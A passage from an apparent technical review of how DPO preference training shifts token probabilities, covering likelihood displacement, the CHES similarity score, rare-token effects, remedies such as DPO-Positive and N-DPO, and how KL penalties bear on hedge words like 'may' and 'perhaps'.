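$$\langle W_w, W_l\rangle + \sum_{z \neq w,l} \pi(z \mid x)\,\langle W_z, W_w - W_l\rangle$$

An invented example with two-number vectors shows how a third word can benefit. The first number stands for agreement and the second for some other feature, such as tone. If "Sure" is (2, 1) and "Yes" is (2, −1), their difference is (0, 2), because the agreement they share cancels out. If "Maybe" is (0, 3), shifting the hidden state by that difference adds 6 to the logit of "Maybe" and only 2 to that of "Sure". The update to the unembeddings favours the chosen token and may or may not outweigh this effect. Razin and colleagues prove that if the hidden state cannot move, the chosen token of a one-token pair never loses probability.

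They tested three models on prompts that asked whether the model would say a given statement. After a round of supervised fine-tuning, they trained each model with DPO on one prompt for 100 steps at a beta of 0.1, and repeated this with up to ten prompts. They left out runs in which the loss rose at any step. The largest fall in the chosen token's probability between any two steps averaged between 0.21 and 0.96:

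| Model | Preference | Largest fall | Chosen token after 100 steps, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 to 0.27 | +0.18 |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | Mostly replaced by other spellings of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.77 | +0.71 |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | +0.84 |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | Replaced by other spellings of "yes" |
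| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | +0.86 |

These falls are less serious than they look. In four of the six cases, the chosen token's probability rose and then fell only part of the way back, so it was still higher after 100 steps than before DPO. The largest fall, from 0.99 to 0.03, mainly moved probability from "Yes" to lowercase versions or versions with a leading space. Some shifts did temporarily reverse the meaning. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" rose by an average of 0.40 in the first five steps.

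Hedges gained probability when Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes". In the five runs that met the stability condition, the three tokens that had gained the most probability after five steps included "Maybe" in one run, with a rise of 0.23, and "Perhaps" in one run, with a rise of 0.34. By step 25, neither was in the top three in any of these runs, and "Sure" had gained most of the probability. With IPO, a variant of DPO that uses a squared loss, "Maybe" was in the top three in five of seven runs at step 25, but its average gain was only 0.03.

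The earlier fine-tuning had taught the model "Maybe" and "Perhaps" as possible answers to some prompts, which probably helped these words gain probability. When Razin and colleagues skipped that stage, the same preference moved probability to the strengthener "certain", which had gained 0.93 by step 25 in all five runs. Displacement can therefore raise the probability of a hedge or a strengthener, depending on the model's geometry when DPO begins. These experiments tracked the probability of hedge words only as complete answers to a yes-or-no question.

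### Scoring whole answers for similarity

In longer answers, the hidden states at different positions also affect one another's predictions. Razin and colleagues condense this into the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y_w, y_l) = \Big\langle \sum_{k} h_{x,\,y_{w,<k}},\ \sum_{k'} h_{x,\,y_{l,<k'}} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_{k} h_{x,\,y_{w,<k}} \Big\|^2$$

Here $h_{x,\,y_{<k}}$ is the hidden state from which the model predicts the answer's $k$-th token. The score has the same form as the condition for gradient entanglement, an inner product minus a squared length, but uses summed hidden states instead of gradients. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen answer's probability. The full theory multiplies the inner product of each pair of hidden states by a coefficient, and CHES sets all the coefficients to one. This approximation is rough because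 about 30% of the coefficients are negative.

CHES still predicted well how far the probability of chosen answers would fall. Razin and colleagues used it to score pairs from UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, another preference dataset, and trained models on 512-pair groups with different scores. On UltraFeedback, ranking the groups by CHES gave exactly the same order as ranking them by the fall in probability, and chosen answers in the lowest-scoring groups gained probability. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the falls. This is consistent with the sentiment experiment because ordinary preference pairs rarely differ by a single word, so edit distance is a poor guide to how the model represents them.

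*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) suggests that an update on one pair also changes the probabilities of related answers in other pairs, and that this interference may lower the probability of chosen answers. If raters rejected "I think" on similar prompts, it could therefore lose probability even on a prompt where it was chosen.

### When both answers are refusals

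Razin and colleagues used DPO to try to make models refuse harmful requests more often, but displacement made them refuse less often. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote two answers to each of about 370 unsafe prompts. A judge model preferred refusals to other answers, and a reward model broke ties. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. After one pass of DPO, Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. For Gemma-2B-IT, it dropped from 80.5% to 54.8%.

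The answers were on-policy, which should limit squeezing, so similarity is a plausible cause. But Razin and colleagues used the highest learning rate at which the loss still fell, 50 times the rate in their single-token experiments, and a lower rate might do less harm.

Refusals differ from hedges, but the result suggests a risk for pairs in which both answers hedge. If raters prefer "It may be a virus" to "It might be a virus", the subtraction removes most of what the two answers share, including the doubt. The loss then does little to keep the model's probability on hedged answers. Pairs of plain answers don't necessarily have the opposite effect. When Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs without refusals, the refusal rate also dropped.

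### A pair that differs only in "is" and "may be"

Suppose the chosen answer begins "The cause may be a virus", the rejected one begins "The cause is a virus", and the rest of the text is identical. As in the squeezing example, the model assigns a probability of 80% to "is" and 12% to "may" after "The cause". If training updates only the output layer, the log-probability of "may" rises by $1 - 0.12 + 0.80 = 1.68$ times the step size.

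The shared words can still make the whole chosen answer less likely. Suppose each shared word has only one alternative, and the model gives the shared word a probability of 60% after "may be" and 50% after "is". The log-probability of each shared word in the chosen answer then falls by 0.08 times the step size. Twenty-one such words cancel the gain at "may", and any more than that make the chosen answer less likely than before. The extra "be" changes little, because it is almost certain after "may". If the shared words are more likely after "is", they gain probability in the chosen answer.

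Sampled answers to this prompt would therefore contain "may" more often even if the log-probability of the chosen answer had fallen. A fall in that log-probability is the usual evidence of displacement, but it does not show that the hedge in the chosen answer became rarer.

If raters prefer the plain version, "may" falls by 1.68 times the step size. Both predictions are less certain once the hidden state can change. "May" can then fall even when it is chosen, if its unembedding is close to that of "is" or if other likely words align better with the difference between the two. The best-aligned words are probably "might" and "could", since that difference should largely represent possibility. The model would then keep hedging in other words. Nobody appears to have tested this, but a researcher could make the prediction before training by calculating $\langle W_z, W_{\mathrm{may}} - W_{\mathrm{is}}\rangle$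 for every token $z$.

A longer rejected answer tends to raise the CHES score of such a pair, because hidden states usually have positive inner products with one another. If every hidden state were the same vector of length one, the score would be the chosen answer's length times the difference between the two lengths (rejected minus chosen). A pair in which an 11-token hedged answer is preferred to a 10-token plain one would then score −11, and the reverse preference would score +10. CHES therefore predicts more displacement when the plain answer is chosen.

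### Remedies as tests of the explanation

If aligned gradients lower the chosen answer, a stronger push on the chosen answer or a weaker one on the rejected answer should prevent it. With weights $d_w$ and $d_l$ on the two pushes, Yuan and colleagues show that the chosen answer rises when

$$\langle g_w, g_l\rangle < \frac{d_w}{d_l}\,\|g_w\|^2$$

In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) analyse two methods that strengthen the upward push on the chosen answer's probability. DPO-Positive adds a penalty, with strength $\lambda$, whenever the chosen answer is less likely under the trained model than under the reference model. The other adds the supervised fine-tuning loss on the chosen answer, multiplied by a coefficient $\alpha$. DPO-Shift, by Yang and colleagues, weakens the downward push on the rejected answer's probability by multiplying that answer's implicit reward by a factor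 $f$ below 1.

| Method | Ratio $d_w/d_l$ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 1 |
| DPO-Positive | $1+\lambda$ while the chosen answer is below its reference level, otherwise 1 | 6 if $\lambda$ is 5 |
| Added fine-tuning term | $1 + 2\alpha/\beta$ at the start, rising as the DPO weight shrinks | 21 if $\alpha$ is 1 and beta is 0.1 |
| DPO-Shift | $1/f$ | 1.05 if $f$ is 0.95 |

Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to summarise Reddit posts. The chosen and rejected answers both tended to lose probability under DPO, while the chosen answer gained probability under DPO-Positive and under methods with a fine-tuning term, as the condition predicts. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) also reports that a fine-tuning term largely suppressed the fall, but it includes no run without the term for comparison.

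The effect of the extra term depends on its strength, $\alpha$. In calculations by Cho and colleagues, an $\alpha$ of 0.01 or 0.1 changed DPO's behaviour little, while an $\alpha$ of 10 pulled the model far from the reference. They also point out that DPO-Positive can still reach its lowest loss by driving the rejected answer's probability to zero.

With $f$ at 0.95, DPO-Shift made held-out chosen answers more likely than DPO did, but it did not improve the model's own answers. Yang and colleagues measured a perplexity of 4.5 on the chosen answers, compared with 19.0 for DPO, which corresponds to typical token probabilities of 22% and 5%. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, Llama 3 8B scored 6.44 with DPO-Shift and 6.51 with DPO, and Qwen 2 7B scored the same with both.

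Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, found much less benefit from DPO-Shift when they trained the small model Pythia-410M for five or six epochs on Anthropic's preference data. The chosen answers' log-probability fell by 11.9 with DPO and by 10.6 with DPO-Shift, while that of unrelated answers fell by 27.6 with DPO and by 25.1 with DPO-Shift. Their method weakens the push on a rejected answer only once that answer has become unlikely. With this method, the log-probability of the chosen answers rose by 1.2 and that of the unrelated answers fell by only 1.4.

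The method's success doesn't show whether squeezing or gradient entanglement caused most of the fall. The method ignores similarity, but it can cut the downward push to less than 1% of its usual strength, which would undo gradient entanglement too.

Filtering by CHES score removes the pairs whose answers are most similar. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-normalised scores, about 18 pairs. Refusal rates then rose instead of falling, and ended higher than when a fine-tuning term was added to the loss. This fits the theory, but the filter also favoured pairs of one refusal and one harmful answer, which give the model a much clearer signal to refuse. A control that kept the mix of pair types fixed would show how much of the benefit came from lower similarity.

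Filtering out similar pairs could discard the clearest evidence of when raters want a hedge, which comes from two versions of an answer that differ only in "is" and "may be". *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) suggests an alternative for pairs with close ratings. DPO on these pairs gave worse results than DPO on pairs with a clear winner, but supervised fine-tuning on their chosen answers improved the model. The same fine-tuning would make a hedge in the chosen answer more likely without training the model against a nearly identical rejected answer.

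### How much the rejected answer dominates

Cho and colleagues argue that displacement occurs because the rejected answer dominates the loss, whether or not the two answers are similar. In their example, the reference model gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. The chosen answer's log-probability can rise by at most 0.92, because a probability cannot exceed 1, while the rejected answer's can fall without limit. Any large gap must therefore come mostly from lowering the rejected answer's probability. This limit matters less for real answers, which run to hundreds of tokens, because their log-probabilities have far more room to rise.

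Bounded-DPO, a proposed remedy, replaces the rejected answer's probability in the loss with a weighted average of its probabilities under the trained and reference models. Pushing the rejected answer's probability towards zero then reduces the loss by only a limited amount. With equal weights and a single training pair, the chosen answer's probability cannot fall below half its value under the reference model as long as the loss keeps falling.

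Although the rejected answer dominates the loss, *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes that the quality of the chosen answers limits how well DPO performs. It also concludes that making the rejected answers worse brings little benefit once the contrast between the two is sufficient.

None of these studies of remedies counted hedges, and protecting the chosen answers could reduce hedging. A fine-tuning term pulls the model towards the wording of those answers. If a model hedges in 10% of its answers and only 4.5% of the chosen answers hedge, close to the rate Zhou and colleagues found, the term would make the chosen answers more likely but lower the model's hedge rate.

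## Whether hedges disappear because they are rare

Hedges may also disappear because they are rare and DPO makes rare tokens rarer, whatever they mean. "Rare" could mean either uncommon in the corpus or unlikely in context, and the two meanings lead to different predictions.

### What each version predicts

Take the opening "The cause" again, with invented probabilities for three possible next words:

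| Next word | Use in English | Probability here | If corpus-rare tokens fade | If contextually unlikely tokens fade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| might | Common | 5% | Keeps its probability | Fades |
| perchance | Very rare | Almost zero | Fades | Fades |
| lies (as in "lies in the wiring") | Common | 2% | Keeps its probability | Fades |

Both versions predict that "perchance" will lose probability, so only the common words can distinguish them. "Lies" also helps test whether meaning matters, because if raters penalise hedges, "might" should lose probability and "lies" should not. The contextual version, like squeezing, also predicts that "might" will gain probability wherever it is already the most likely next word.

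"May", "might" and "perhaps" are common words, so rarity in the corpus cannot explain their loss. At most, it could explain why a model drops unusual hedges and keeps everyday ones. Even an unusual hedge like "perchance" may not be a rare token, since a tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) can split it into "per" and "chance".

### Corpus-rare tokens in pretraining and in DPO

Rare tokens do get less training during pretraining, when a model first learns to continue text. In *TIDE*, Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026) calculated that over 200 billion tokens of text, the vector representing the rarest token in their sample would be updated about 1,660 times, and the vectors for the most common tokens about 1.66 billion times each.

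*Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2021) found that training also handicaps rare tokens by pushing their unembeddings away from the current hidden state whenever the next token is a different one. A rare token gets many of these pushes and few in the opposite direction. Weakening them in a small model cut the perplexity of rare tokens from 439 to 75, which corresponds to a rise in typical probability from 0.2% to 1.3%. The perplexity of frequent tokens hardly changed.

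In DPO, these pushes largely cancel. If token $r$ appears in neither answer, one step changes its unembedding by

$$\Delta W_r = C\Big(\sum_{k} \pi(r \mid x, y_{l,<k})\, h_{x,\,y_{l,<k}} - \sum_{k} \pi(r \mid x, y_{w,<k})\, h_{x,\,y_{w,<k}}\Big)$$

where $C$ is again the learning rate times the DPO weight. The rejected answer pulls the unembedding towards its hidden states, and the chosen answer pushes it away from similar ones. Each term also contains the token's own probability, so a token with a probability of one in a million barely moves. If chosen answers tend to be longer than rejected ones, a small push away remains. Neither paper studied preference training, so a corpus-frequency effect in DPO is still a conjecture.

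### How large a push an unlikely token gets

The contextual version draws support from a common claim that unlikely tokens dominate the gradient. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *ConfPO*, explain this by rewriting the gradient of a token's log-probability:

$$\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y)\| = \frac{\|\nabla_\theta \pi(y)\|}{\pi(y)}$$

Dividing by a tiny probability seems to produce an enormous gradient, but the numerator shrinks as well. The derivative of $\pi_y$ is $\pi_y(1-\pi_y)$ with respect to the token's own logit and $-\pi_y\pi_i$ with respect to the logit of any other token $i$. Dividing by $\pi_y$ therefore leaves

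$$\frac{\partial \log \pi_y}{\partial z_y} = 1 - \pi_y, \qquad \frac{\partial \log \pi_y}{\partial z_i} = -\pi_i$$

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, derive the same cancellation for reinforcement learning. The absolute values of these derivatives add up to $2(1-\pi_y)$, the measure of gradient size that Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use in *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation*. It can never exceed 2:

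| Probability of the token | One divided by the probability | Size of the logit gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.01 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 10 | 1.80 |
| 1% | 100 | 1.98 |
| 0.0001% | 1,000,000 | 2.00 |

A token with a 1% probability gets 99 times the push of one with a 99% probability. Lowering a token's probability from 1% to 0.0001% increases the push by only 1%.

Unlikely tokens can dominate an update even when they are few. Suppose an answer has 80 tokens with a probability of 99% each and 20 with a probability of 10% each. The 20 unlikely tokens contribute 96% of the total logit gradient. DPO gives every token in an answer the same weight, so these differences come only from the tokens' probabilities.

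The gradient with respect to the model's weights also depends on the layers below the logits. Yang, Luo and colleagues prove that at every layer, the size of the gradient from one token lies between two fixed multiples of $1-\pi_y$, if there is a limit to how much each layer can stretch or shrink gradients. They also measured the gradient over all the weights and found that its size was roughly proportional to $1-\pi_y$.

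Yoon and colleagues found a strong negative rank correlation between a token's probability and its gradient. This fits both formulas, since $1/\pi_y$ and $1-\pi_y$ both fall as the probability rises. They also attribute most of the variation in gradient size to the denominator, but the numerator contains the same factor, so this does not show that the gradient grows without limit.

### The direction of the push

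A large gradient does not mean that the token loses probability. For "might", at 5%, the direct change in its logit depends on its role at that position:

| Role of "might" | Change in its logit, in units of the step size |
|---|---|
| Next token in the chosen answer | +0.95 |
| Next token in the rejected answer | −0.95 |
| Bystander while another token is pushed up | −0.05 |
| Bystander while another token is pushed down | +0.05 |

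An unlikely hedge in a chosen answer therefore gets almost the largest possible upward push. If raters are neutral about hedging, the upward and downward pushes roughly balance, whatever their size.

Low probability does amplify any imbalance in the data. With the probabilities from the squeezing example, one direct push changes the log-probability of "might" (5%) by 1.56 times the step size and that of "is" (80%) by 0.06 times. In the human rankings that Zhou and colleagues studied, hedges were slightly more common in rejected texts, so downward pushes would slightly outnumber upward ones. The net effect would be strongest where the hedge was already unlikely.

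When "might" is a bystander, it gets only a tiny direct push, and it loses probability mainly when a likelier word gains, as in squeezing. Pushes on unlikely tokens also affect other words through the shared weights. Yang, Luo and colleagues ran a reinforcement-learning update using only tokens with a probability below 25%, and the probabilities of likely tokens changed more than in an update using only tokens above 75%. They used GRPO on logic puzzles, but a model trained with DPO also shares its weights across tokens.

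### Which tokens lose the most

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) measured how DPO changes the log-probability of each token in an answer, compared with the reference model. In Llama 3.1 8B, most changes were between −2.5 and 2.5, but the largest fall in each answer was most often near 10. A fall of 10 makes a token about 22,000 times less likely, so one token can account for much of the fall in an answer's probability.

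Their appendix covers two other models. In Mistral 7B, the log-probability of 4.9% of tokens fell by at least 2. The average fall was 4.09 for these outliers and 0.30 for all tokens, so the outliers account for about 68% of the net fall. In OLMo 7B, 1.8% of tokens account for about the same share.

Part of this concentration arises because the tokens were chosen by how far they fell. If the changes in Mistral followed a bell curve with the same average and spread, the lowest 4.9% would still account for about 41% of the net fall. The actual share is well above that, so selection doesn't explain all of the concentration, though it does make it look stronger than it is.

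Most of the outliers listed in the appendix are ordinary tokens. The most frequent in Mistral include punctuation marks, line breaks, "the", "a" and "and". Of Mistral's outliers, 53.5% are labelled subword fragments, although this group includes whole words such as "powerful" and "personality". Another 18.8% are function words and 12.2% are punctuation. In OLMo, the largest groups are content words (35.6%) and whitespace (19.7%).

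The lists of DPO's outliers contain no hedges. "May" and "seems" appear once each, but only for a modified version of SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model. The closest word to a hedge in OLMo's DPO list is "I", which occurs 18 times and can begin "I think" but also "I can help".

These lists cannot show that DPO spares hedges. The listed tokens make up only about 23% of Mistral's outliers, and "may" could be among the unlisted function words. It could have been an outlier up to 31 times without making the list. If it occurred only 60 times in the whole sample, that would be more than half its uses. A useful comparison would divide each word's outlier count by its total occurrences.

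The same problem affects any conclusion about corpus frequency. "The" was an outlier 77 times, which shows that a very common token can lose a lot of probability. But if "the" made up 4% of the sample, only 3.3% of its uses were outliers, which is below the average. Im and colleagues also do not report the outliers' probabilities before training. They suggest that low probability may have caused the large falls, but their argument relies on dividing by the probability. The gradient with respect to the logits is bounded, which makes that effect much weaker.

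### Preserving the pair's combined probability

To limit likelihood displacement, Im and colleagues add a penalty that discourages changes in the combined probability of the two answers:

$$\lambda\left(\log \frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \bar\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x) + \bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)^2$$

Here $\bar\pi(y \mid x) = \pi(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$ is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, which adjusts for its length $|y|$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a mean of 0.5 and the rejected one 0.4. If training moves them to 0.6 and 0.3, the sum is unchanged and there is no penalty. If both fall, to 0.4 and 0.2, the penalty is $0.16\lambda$.

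The method, called N-DPO, also uses length-adjusted probabilities in the main DPO loss. These do not add up to one over all possible answers, so keeping the pair's total constant does not hold constant the true probability left for other answers. A hedged answer outside the pair can still lose probability to a plain one.

N-DPO improved on DPO in all three models. The table shows the win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following that corrects for answer length, and the average change from the reference model on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning:

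| Model | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, N-DPO | Change on other tests, DPO | Change on other tests, N-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 23.7% | 25.5% | −2.8 points | −1.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.7% | 25.0% | −3.3 points | +3.0 points |
| OLMo 7B | 9.0% | 9.9% | −1.6 points | +0.7 points |

The penalty accounts for only part of the gain. In a separate comparison, adding it to length-adjusted DPO raised the win rate by 0.7 to 1.9 points.

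N-DPO's effect on outliers was inconsistent. In Llama 3.1, the largest falls became much smaller. In Mistral, the average outlier fell by 6.02 with N-DPO and 4.09 with DPO, and the largest fall grew from 22.6 to 40.3. The N-DPO runs used about three times the learning rate, which may explain the difference. Im and colleagues did not count hedges, and nothing in the penalty favours a hedged answer over a plain one.

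### Leaving frequent tokens out of the loss

In *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested corpus frequency more directly. In Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless replies, 69 distinct tokens made up 55.1% of all response tokens and 85.9% of the overlap between chosen and rejected answers. The proposed method leaves out such tokens when summing each answer's implicit reward. They remain in the text and in the softmax, so updates on other tokens can still change the masked tokens' probability.

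For the training runs, Saini and colleagues masked each token that made up more than 0.2% of the response text, or about 50 distinct tokens. On AlpacaEval 2, the win rate rose from 50.4% to 53.1% for Llama 3 8B and from 49.7% to 52.8% for Qwen2.5 7B. The gain depended on the threshold. With Llama, the win rate was 48.2% when about 25 tokens were masked and 42.7% when about 100 were, both worse than ordinary DPO.

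The published lists of masked tokens, which come from UltraFeedback prompts, contain only one modal verb, "can". It usually expresses ability or permission, though it can also mark possibility. "May", "might" and "could" are absent, so the method still trains on them directly. The paper does not list the 69 tokens from the Anthropic data.

The lists include "is" and "be", so masking affects pairs that differ in hedging. In the earlier example, ordinary DPO lowers the log-probability of "may" by 1.68 times the step size when raters prefer "The cause is" to "The cause may be". Masking "is" removes the update that raises "is" but keeps the one that lowers "may". The log-probability of "may" therefore still falls by 1.42 times the step size, so most of the training signal about hedging remains.

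Saini and colleagues argue that frequent tokens carry little information about preferences. When they gave a reward model only the masked (frequent) tokens from each answer, its choices matched those of human raters 51.7% of the time, close to chance. With only the remaining tokens, the figure was 61.4%. This supports giving less weight to tokens such as "the" and commas, but it does not show that rarer tokens become less likely during DPO.

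Masking 50 low-frequency tokens lowered Llama's win rate slightly, to 49.6%, and masking 50 random tokens gave 50.2%. Neither is a fair comparison with masking the 50 most frequent tokens, which cover far more text. For Qwen, it took about 21,000 distinct random tokens on average to cover as much text. Saini and colleagues compared how much these selections overlapped between answers, but did not train models with them. Giving gradually more weight to rarer tokens barely raised the win rate, to 50.6%.

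### Training only on unlikely tokens

ConfPO selects tokens by their probability in context. At each step, it keeps only the tokens whose probability is no higher than the average for their answer. If that average is 60%, the method trains on "may" where its probability is 12% but skips it where its probability is 80%, whereas a frequency mask would treat both cases alike.

Yoon and colleagues developed the method for SimPO and applied it to DPO as well. With DPO, it raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 18.1% to 23.3% for Mistral 7B and from 25.4% to 29.4% for Llama 3 8B. With SimPO, the method used 40% to 49% of the tokens. It raised Mistral's win rate from 27.1% to 28.9%, while a random selection of the same size lowered it to 23.3%, so the choice of tokens mattered. Training with SimPO only on likely tokens brought no improvement, even though the model learned to distinguish chosen from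 rejected answers.

These results suggest that much of what a model learns in preference training comes from unlikely tokens. The evidence from reinforcement learning is more mixed. Yang, Luo and colleagues improved GRPO by reducing the weight of unlikely tokens, while Shao and colleagues improved several mathematics scores by increasing that weight when training a small model to imitate a larger one. Whether extra weight helps may depend on the training signal.

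Yang, Luo and colleagues also counted some strengtheners, and found that "must be" and forms of "definite" were less common when unlikely tokens got less weight than in ordinary GRPO. But "must be" often marks a valid deduction in logic puzzles, so the drop is weak evidence about overconfidence. Yoon and colleagues counted neither hedges nor strengtheners. Their method should amplify the raters' preference for or against an unlikely hedge.

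### Separating frequency from probability

Frequent tokens are often easy to predict, so frequency and probability overlap in these experiments. The frequency mask may work by removing predictable tokens, as ConfPO does. To find a separate effect of frequency, researchers would need to compare tokens that have the same probability in context but different corpus frequencies. None of these studies made this comparison for hedges.

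The closest evidence on hedge-like words favours the contextual version, that words disappear where the model gives them low probability. In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics with GRPO and recorded the probability of words such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps" each time the model wrote them. As training continued, the model seldom wrote these words where they were unlikely, and most of the remaining uses were where they were very likely. Rarity in the corpus cannot explain this, since the words are common and the same word survived in some contexts but not in others.

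Of the words that Huang and colleagues found were lost, such as "wait", only "perhaps" is a hedge, and their study covered the working in mathematics problems, not final answers. They attribute the loss to excessive penalties on these words in low-scoring solutions, so it need not come from the draining of bystander tokens. When they rewarded the model for higher entropy, irrelevant words such as "cost" and "fine" became more common at low probabilities. The irrelevant words had a lower average probability than "wait" and similar words, so the comparison does not show whether meaning matters when probability is equal.

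The remedy protects unlikely tokens in low-scoring solutions, but only those with at least 2% of the top token's probability. If "is" has a probability of 80%, the cutoff is 1.6%. The method could then protect "might" at 5% and "lies" at 2%, but not "perchance", which falls below the cutoff. It raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks to 60.2%, 2.66 points above the best earlier method. This is a reason to preserve some unlikely words during training, but the method selects them by probability, so it would protect plain alternatives as well as hedges.

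## What the KL penalty protects and what it leaves exposed

The KL penalty in the RLHF objective discourages departures from the reference model. In the ideal solution, this keeps unlikely words from becoming even less likely, provided that raters are neutral about them. But DPO reaches that solution only with unlimited data and a perfect optimiser, and the loss it trains on lacks much of this protection.

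### What the ideal solution preserves

As the formula for the ideal policy showed, answers that earn the same reward keep the odds they had under the reference model. For any two answers, the log-odds are:

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\beta}$$

The KL penalty does not suppress rare wording by itself at any strength, because its coefficient, beta, appears only in the last term, which is zero when the rewards are equal.

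The KL penalty does not favour rare wording either. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that a less likely answer becomes as probable as a more likely one when its extra reward equals beta times the difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. In one simulation, the formula put this crossover at a beta of 0.132, and the optimised model switched its preference between 0.15 and 0.10. If the reference model gives a hedged answer a probability of 5% and the plain version 95%, the hedged answer needs 0.29 more reward at a beta of 0.1 and 1.47 more at 0.5. Raters would have to prefer it 57% of the time in the first case and 81% in the second. A strong penalty therefore also holds back justified hedges that the reference model seldom writes.

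*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) also proves that if the reference model gives every option some probability, the ideal policy does too, and concludes that the policy cannot collapse onto a few options. This is a weak guarantee for hedging, because a hedge with a probability of one in a billion still satisfies it.

### Many outcomes with the same loss

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' log-ratios (their implicit rewards divided by beta). Suppose training raises the chosen answer's log-probability by 10, making it about 22,000 times more likely, and lowers the rejected answer's by 20. The difference is 30, and at a beta of 0.1 the loss is about 0.05. The difference and the loss are the same if the chosen answer's log-probability instead falls by 20, making it about 485 million times less likely, and the rejected answer's falls by 50.

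*C2-DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem as underspecified, because the loss gives one equation for two unknown probabilities. Both can approach zero while the equation still holds. Any single long answer has a negligible share of the total probability to begin with, so a drop in its probability matters mainly as a sign that similar answers have become less likely too.

An opening that the two answers share also does not affect the loss, because its log-probability cancels in the subtraction. If both begin with "It may be", training could cut that opening from 20% of answers to 0.2% without changing the loss on that pair. A KL penalty over the model's whole distribution would reflect the change.

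### Answers outside the training pairs

In RLHF, the model writes new answers during training, and the penalty applies to whatever it writes. DPO computes its log-ratios only on the answers in the dataset. Asadi and colleagues show how little this constrains the rest. They replace the full KL penalty with a sum over the training answers alone:

$$\beta \sum_{y \in S_x} \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

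Here $S_x$ is the set of chosen and rejected answers to prompt $x$. The two objectives have different ideal solutions, but the derivation that turns RLHF into DPO gives the same loss for both.

The partial sum can be negative, so it isn't a true divergence. If two training answers each fall from 10% to 5%, the sum is −0.07, which improves the objective. The probability they lose can move to other answers without penalty. Asadi and colleagues prove that, under this objective, a training answer, whether chosen or rejected, ends up with at most 37% ($1/e$) of its reference probability if some answer outside the pairs has at least as high a reward. The result concerns the optimum of the partial objective, so it doesn't prove that every DPO run behaves this way, but the loss doesn't prevent it.

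In *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), models trained with DPO and IPO on Anthropic's preference data did significantly worse on commonsense and mathematics benchmarks unrelated to that data, a practical sign of the missing constraint. A model trained with an explicit penalty for moving away from the reference model kept its scores. These benchmarks don't measure hedging, but if a loss fails to preserve arithmetic ability on unrelated prompts, there is no particular reason to expect it to preserve words like "perhaps" there.

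Asadi and colleagues think explicit protection may be unnecessary because DPO gives a model little incentive to move probability among answers unlike those in the preference pairs. In their runs, a larger beta went with a smaller KL divergence on test prompts. But they estimated the reverse KL from the trained model's own samples, and that measure barely changes when the model loses an uncommon hedge.

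### The low cost of losing a small share

Suppose the reference model hedges in 5% of its answers to a question. The table shows the KL divergence, in nats, after training lowers that share. The calculation considers only whether an answer hedges. The last two columns show how strongly each penalty would push the hedge's logit back up, before multiplication by beta.

| Hedge rate after training | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Pull from reverse KL | Pull from forward KL |
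|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.018 | 0.025 |
| 0.5% | 0.035 | 0.071 | 0.012 | 0.045 |
| 0.05% | 0.048 | 0.182 | 0.002 | 0.050 |
| 0 | 0.051 | Infinite | 0 | 0.050 |

Removing the hedge altogether gives a reverse KL of 0.051 nats, less than one and a half times the value for making the hedge ten times rarer. Reverse KL gives little weight to the missing hedges because the trained model hardly ever hedges, whereas forward KL still counts the 5% of the reference model's answers that do.

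*CARE-RFT* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for reasoning, describes the penalty on downward moves as effectively unbounded under a variant called skew reverse KL. This is consistent with the point above, because the two claims concern different quantities. Under ordinary reverse KL too, the penalty per unit of probability removed grows without limit as the hedge's probability approaches zero. But the probability left to remove shrinks faster, so the total penalty stays small. Training adjusts logits, and the penalty's pull on the hedge's logit fades to zero.

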